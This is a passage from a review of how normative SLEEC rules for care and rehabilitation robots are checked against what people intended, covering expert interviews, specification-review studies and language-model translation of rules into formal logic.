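The comparison also disadvantages rules, because the researchers deliberately gave the rule-following robot an incomplete set. One more exception, for a resident who has been inside for more than 15 minutes, would have made it check at about the same time. Stored cases may still help in situations that no exception covers, but the robot that uses them can compare cases only on features its designers chose to record, so it is no better prepared than a rule-following robot for a fact that nobody thought to include. Rule bending also makes the robot harder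 to verify, since a checker can no longer treat every broken rule as a fault.

#### Living with incomplete rules

Particularism is a stronger objection to claiming that a rule set captures a moral norm than to using rules in a particular robot. A curtain robot needs acceptable rules for the few things it can do in the places where it will work, not a complete theory of privacy. Leaving severe physical problems to other software, as the rehabilitation robot's designers did, keeps the rule set manageable, but someone still has to make sure that the other software handles them. Even a robot with a limited task can face complicated circumstances, as the fall and the smoke alarm show.

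People can also revise the rules. With an enforcer like the one in *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, a team can add a missing exception while the robot is in use, but they may not discover that it is missing until the robot has treated someone badly.

When the rules do not settle a case, the robot can refer the decision to a person. Silva Junior and colleagues propose this for conflicts that the system cannot resolve itself, during design or in operation. It works best when there is time to wait for an answer. After a fall and a smoke alarm, there may be less than two minutes, and the unresolved question is whether the robot may contact anyone. The robot must also recognise that it needs help. It can detect a conflict between its rules, but a missing exception gives no such signal because the rules still seem to give a clear answer.

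If none of this is enough, the developers can cancel the robot. Calinescu and colleagues regard cancellation as a positive outcome when stakeholders cannot agree on the rules, when a necessary capability is infeasible, or when removing the robot's problematic abilities would make it no longer useful. For example, if no affordable system could tell an unconscious user from one who is refusing help, the team might have to abandon the robot's emergency service. Calinescu and colleagues list formal criteria for deciding when the remaining gaps are small enough to go ahead as an open problem.

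## Checking that the formal rule says what was meant

A rule set can be free of conflicts and followed exactly, yet still require something nobody wanted. For example, the stray "not" in the rehabilitation robot's first rule stops the robot from ever asking to keep the door open. The rule creates no contradiction and an enforcer could execute it without error, so a reader can recognise the mistake only by thinking about what the authors must have meant.

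Such mistakes can go unnoticed because SLEEC researchers also use "validation" to mean consistency checks. For instance, *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) calls one stage of its method "well-formedness validation". A team told that its rules are "validated" should ask whether anyone has compared them with what people wanted.

### Why a proof cannot settle the question

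A proof connects one formal statement to another. Suppose a team writes part of its intention as a second formula, "nobody outside ever sees the user undressed", and tests the curtain rule against it. The test fails because the rule opens the curtains for an undressed user who is highly distressed. The team still has to decide which formula is wrong, and it can't tell from the formulas alone. It could use a third formula to decide, but someone would have to check that this one says what the team meant.

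Lahiri (2026) argues in *Intent Formalization* that only the user can say whether a specification is correct. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) likewise concludes that no formal guarantee is possible as long as the intention exists only in someone's mind and in an imperfect description.

Software can still help people notice a mistake. In one of Lahiri's examples, GPT-4 wrote a specification for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. The specification required every element of the result to appear in both lists and none to appear twice. Expert reviewers labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. An automated test exposed the gap by trying the specification on examples of right and wrong results. The right results had to come from outside the specification.

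### Wording and paraphrase

The easiest check is to look for words with two meanings before writing any formulas. In the original curtain rule, the user "tells" the robot to open the curtains, and the robot "tells" the user why it can't. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* replaces the first "tells" with "asks" and the second with "says", so that nobody uses the same symbol for a request and an explanation.

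The rehabilitation robot's rule about data has a less obvious ambiguity. The robot shares a patient's training or medical data with "a person" who asks for it, unless the patient has not consented or the person is unauthorised. "A person" was probably meant to refer to visitors and staff, but it also includes the patient. Read literally, the rule makes the robot refuse to show patients their own data if they have not consented to sharing it.

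Once the formula is written, someone can translate it back into plain language for the rule's authors to review. The translation should avoid "unless", because the same sentence would fit both readings of the word. "If the user is dressed, the robot opens the curtains, however distressed they are" is less ambiguous.

Even a clear paraphrase may not be enough for people to tell whether a formal rule says what was meant. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people to check specifications for a simulated game of capture the flag. Each specification limited how the blue team could move, and participants had to say whether every plan that obeyed it would win, whether it allowed losing plans, or whether it allowed no plan at all. They saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees.

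On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who approved all of them would have scored about 50%. Participants did not do significantly better with the English version than with the formulas. They tended to approve specifications, including those that allowed the blue team to lose, and they were almost as confident when wrong as when right. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better.

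The task was harder than reading a curtain rule, because participants had to imagine every movement a formula allowed. The English text was also a symbol-by-symbol translation rather than a good paraphrase. Still, the bias towards approval is a reason not to rely on asking reviewers whether a rule looks right.

### Asking about concrete situations

People can judge a situation without understanding the formula that covers it. A team might ask them, "The user is dressed but very distressed and wants the curtains open. What should the robot do?" If their answer differs from the formula's result, either the answer or the formula needs to change.

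The most useful situations for checking a rule are those in which plausible versions of it give different results. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that generates several candidate programs from a request and looks for inputs on which their outputs differ. For the request "find the shared elements from two lists", the user might have to say whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards the programs that keep duplicates. In a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it, and found the work less demanding. The problems were small benchmark tasks, so the size of the gain may differ for rules about privacy or distress.

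Research on law comes closer to normative rules. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine language models formalise ten provisions of EU law. A solver then listed the cases in which two versions of the same provision gave different answers. About half of the 304 pairs with enough in common to compare differed on at least one case. One of the nine models, Claude Opus 4.6, turned a selection of these cases into 148 short scenarios.

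In one scenario, a company sells police forces a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions of the EU AI Act prohibited this and four did not, because they differed on how far an exception for law enforcement extends. Published commentary on the Act is divided over the same wording. In another scenario, about a gym contract, the versions differed because one model mistakenly required two conditions where either was enough.

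Comparing versions can't reveal an error they all share. Vernie and Grabmair found such an error in the gym example, where two models made the same mistake about what the law defines. They did not check whether the scenarios accurately described the cases the solver found, or test them with legal experts.

### Simulating the model

Simulation shows what the formal rules do before anyone connects them to a robot. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* describes a process that includes random simulation, in which ASMETA picks values for the conditions and runs the model. Automatic checks look for rules that can never apply and for forbidden combinations of obligations. For most outputs, though, a person has to judge whether the robot did the right thing.

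Random values can even hide a mistake. Suppose the formal model contains the rule about the door as printed. Some random runs will set "permission asked" to true, and the robot will then appear to ask for permission. In reality the condition could never become true, because the robot would have to ask first. A simulation of a whole visit, in which each action affects what happens next, would show the robot doing nothing when the patient arrives, wants privacy and finds the room too warm.

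### Discussing counterexamples

Tools that search for faults also give people situations to discuss. LEGOS-SLEEC, for example, can show a sequence of events in which the robot obeys every rule but something undesirable happens. Users of its first version complained that the output listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered. Kolyakov and colleagues therefore built a second version that leaves out the irrelevant values and, for undesirable outcomes, points to rules that mention the same events.

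They tested it with a philosopher, a software engineer, a psychologist and a doctor. Each participant used both versions, on different rule sets, to resolve a situational conflict and an insufficiency. These are the times, presumably in minutes:

| | Conflict, old version | Conflict, new version | Insufficiency, old version | Insufficiency, new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosopher | 3.39 | 2.36 | 4.26 | 3.10 |
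| Software engineer | 3.51 | 2.42 | 5.82 | 2.69 |
| Psychologist | 6.27 | 2.49 | 6.46 | 2.45 |
| Doctor | 1.50 | 1.15 | 3.30 | 1.29 |

All four participants were faster with the new version, but that is too small a sample to estimate the gain reliably. The new version also autocompleted words, which would have saved time whatever the quality of its explanations. Its list of related rules helped when it was short. For a forest drone, the tool listed nine rules, but one participant used only one of them and another used four. The study did not report whether the repaired rules matched what the participants wanted.

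Kleijwegt and colleagues tested their language-model tool with two small groups of experts in fields such as law, ethics and psychology. The researchers planted faults in two rule sets for the groups to fix. Each group used the language model on one rule set and then worked on the other without it, with 25 minutes for each. With the model, one group fixed all four faults in 12.5 minutes and the other in 25. Without it, each group fixed only two before time ran out.

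The participants liked the explanations, but some of the suggested rules had syntax errors. Both groups also used the model in their first task, so tiredness may have slowed them down in the second. A group was counted as successful once the checker found no more faults, which is a weak test of a repair. In one of the paper's examples, one rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and another forbids the call if the emergency level is low. Deleting the ban or adding an exception to the duty to call would each satisfy the checker, but after a minor fall the robot would call for help only under the first repair.

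### Interviews about the rehabilitation robot

*Runtime Enforcement* reports a review of the rehabilitation robot's rules by four outside academics. Two of the researchers interviewed them one at a time. All four worked in computing-related fields, such as logic, formal verification and software engineering, and had published research on SLEEC rules. The researchers used convenience sampling, which means choosing people who are easy to reach. They revised the rules as the interviews went on, so later experts reviewed text that earlier ones had influenced.

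For each rule, the researchers asked whether it would prevent or reduce unethical behaviour, whether it matched the right ethical principles, and whether it had the right labels (social, legal, ethical, empathetic or cultural). At the end, they asked whether any rules were missing.

The experts judged the rules generally correct, but their feedback led to several changes. The first rule originally ended with an exception for physical discomfort. The first expert suggested revising this exception, and the third refined it into the current one, which covers a patient who wants the door closed in a room that is too warm. The third expert also proposed two rules for what the robot should do once the patient has answered, and the fourth adjusted them to avoid inconsistencies. The first expert suggested a new rule about encouraging tired patients unless they prefer to exercise in silence, and the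 third refined it.

The experts disagreed about the rule on sharing data. Its exception forbids the robot to share a patient's data without consent, and the researchers had linked this to the principle of autonomy. The first expert objected that the exception reflects a legal requirement and does not promote autonomy. The second and fourth thought it did protect autonomy. The researchers sided with the first expert, and in the final table they linked the exception to privacy and to explaining the refusal. The third expert pointed out that the rule affects both the patient and the person asking, so the researchers also added to the table whom each principle concerns.

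This dispute did not change what the robot does, but it could affect later revisions. Suppose the law allowed a hospital to share certain data without consent. A team that saw the exception as purely legal might then drop it for those data. But if the exception also serves autonomy, the patient's refusal still counts against sharing the data.

The researchers interviewed no patients or nurses, although the robot instructs patients and sends alerts to nurses. Patients might have strong views about a robot that encourages them when they are hurt, and nurses would know which alerts they could respond to. The experts reviewed the written rules and not the formal model, so the interviews are not evidence that the two match. The stray "not" about permission is in the rule that the experts helped revise most.

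The project behind the home-care robot ALMI had more contact with the robot's intended users. According to Calinescu and colleagues, the project defined the robot's two main uses with potential users and carers at an Alzheimer's centre in Barcelona. But the Normative Requirements Repository lists the writers of ALMI's rules as a computer scientist, an engineer and two psychologists, one of whom also had expertise in law.

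### Language models as translators

A language model could also write the formal rule. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that models produce valid syntax more than 90% of the time in linear temporal logic, the logic that FRET uses. Errors of meaning are more common, and the survey found no study in which their rate was below 10% for open-ended tasks.

Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured such errors on 20 rules about solid white lines on German roads. They had GPT-4.1, by now an old model, translate the rules into the logic language Prolog, and checked the results by hand:

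| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| Restricted English, with 19 examples in the prompt | 11 of 20 |
| Ordinary English, with 19 examples in the prompt | 12 of 20 |
| Ordinary English, with instructions to analyse the rule and describe the scene first | 15 of 20 |

The best method beat ordinary English by only three rules. One mistranslation changed the "or" in "straight ahead or turning left" to "and". The model captured many exceptions, but often failed to specify which of two conflicting rules takes priority. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 requirements reached or approached perfect scores, but recommends that people check complex ones containing "if... then", a description that fits any SLEEC rule with several exceptions.

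A translation can look correct and still be wrong. This happened with three of the four norms that a model from January 2024 translated in *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One of the three translations, about a satellite and the International Space Station, measured distance along the Earth's surface and ignored altitude, so it would put the distance between two objects at zero even if one were 400 kilometres directly above the other.

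A formal rule can also make an exception too broad. Nguyen, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *GDPR Auto-Formalization with AI Agents and Human Verification*, had one AI agent formalise European data protection law and four others check the results. Human reviewers then examined 120 of the samples that had passed. In one sample, a company hires a health provider to examine its workers. The law lets the provider process their medical data, but the formal rule extended this exception to the employer's personnel department, which wanted the workers' anxiety scores. The rule was coherent and ran without error. The reviewers selected clear cases instead of a random sample, so the study doesn't give a general error rate.

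Giving an AI more structure can help it write formal rules. *From Legal Text to Executable Decision Models* (2026) used 95 decision models from Dutch planning law. When the researchers specified the inputs and outputs, the AI's versions became 37–54% more similar to the ones in official use. A SLEEC team could likewise agree on its events and measures before asking an AI to write rules.

Newer models make far fewer mistakes, at least in mathematics. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) examines translations of mathematical statements into the proof language Lean. The paper's own agent relied on an older model, and an estimated 30% of its usable translations were unfaithful. Reviewers found errors in 0.5% of translations for GPT-6 Astra and 1.4% for Opus 5.5. These figures are minimums, because the reviewers looked only at translations that an AI judge had rejected.

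None of these studies tested SLEEC rules, so their error rates are only a rough guide. A mathematical statement usually has one accepted meaning, whereas a rule with "unless" or "highly distressed" may have several. A better model will make fewer mistakes with "and" and "or", but it can't work out the intended meaning if the stakeholders have never settled on one.

### A worked check for one rule

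A team can find out which reading of "unless" it needs by asking about the contexts where the two readings differ. The original curtain rule is no use for this, because both readings open the curtains for a dressed but highly distressed user. The rehabilitation robot's mealtime reminder works better:

- When the patient is not ready to eat, the robot reminds them,
- unless they are asleep, in which case it gently wakes them within five minutes or else alerts the nurse,
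- unless they are in REM sleep, in which case it lets them sleep and informs the nurse,
- unless they are at risk of hypoglycaemia, in which case it alerts the nurse.

The three conditions have eight combinations, but two are impossible because nobody is in REM sleep while awake. The other six are:

| Patient | At risk of hypoglycaemia | Nested reading | Last-match reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awake | no | Remind | Remind |
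| Awake | yes | **Remind** | **Alert nurse** |
| Asleep, not REM | no | Wake gently | Wake gently |
| Asleep, not REM | yes | **Wake gently** | **Alert nurse** |
| REM sleep | no | Let sleep, inform nurse | Let sleep, inform nurse |
| REM sleep | yes | Alert nurse | Alert nurse |

The team therefore needs to ask two questions:

1. It is lunchtime, and a patient is awake but not ready to eat. Their smartwatch shows a risk of dangerously low blood sugar. What should the robot do?
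2. The same patient is asleep, but not in REM sleep. What should the robot do?

The people who wrote the rule should answer separately, before they discuss it and without seeing either formula. A nurse and a patient should answer too. Open questions are better than "Is it right that the robot reminds the patient?" because people readily approve what they are shown.

If everyone would alert the nurse in both cases, the last-match reading is right. The team can make both readings give that result by changing the conditions of the exceptions to "asleep or at risk", "in REM sleep or at risk" and "at risk". If people would remind the first patient and wake the second, the nested reading is right, and the team only has to change the last condition to "in REM sleep and at risk". If someone says the robot should both remind the patient and alert the nurse, the team would have to write a new obligation,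 because neither reading requires both. If the answers conflict, the stakeholders disagree about the rule itself and have to settle that before anyone can translate it correctly.

For a rule with many exceptions, a solver can list the differing contexts, as in Vernie and Grabmair's method. Here, one pattern could describe both differences: "at risk and not in REM sleep". The team should still ask about the sleeping and waking patients separately, because people may want a different response for each.

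A few questions should also cover contexts where the readings agree, since both may be wrong. If a patient at risk is in REM sleep, the robot alerts the nurse under both readings, but neither specifies whether it should wake the patient in the meantime. If a patient at risk is ready to eat, the reminder rule doesn't apply, so the robot delivers lunch and nobody tells the nurse, which may not be what the authors wanted.
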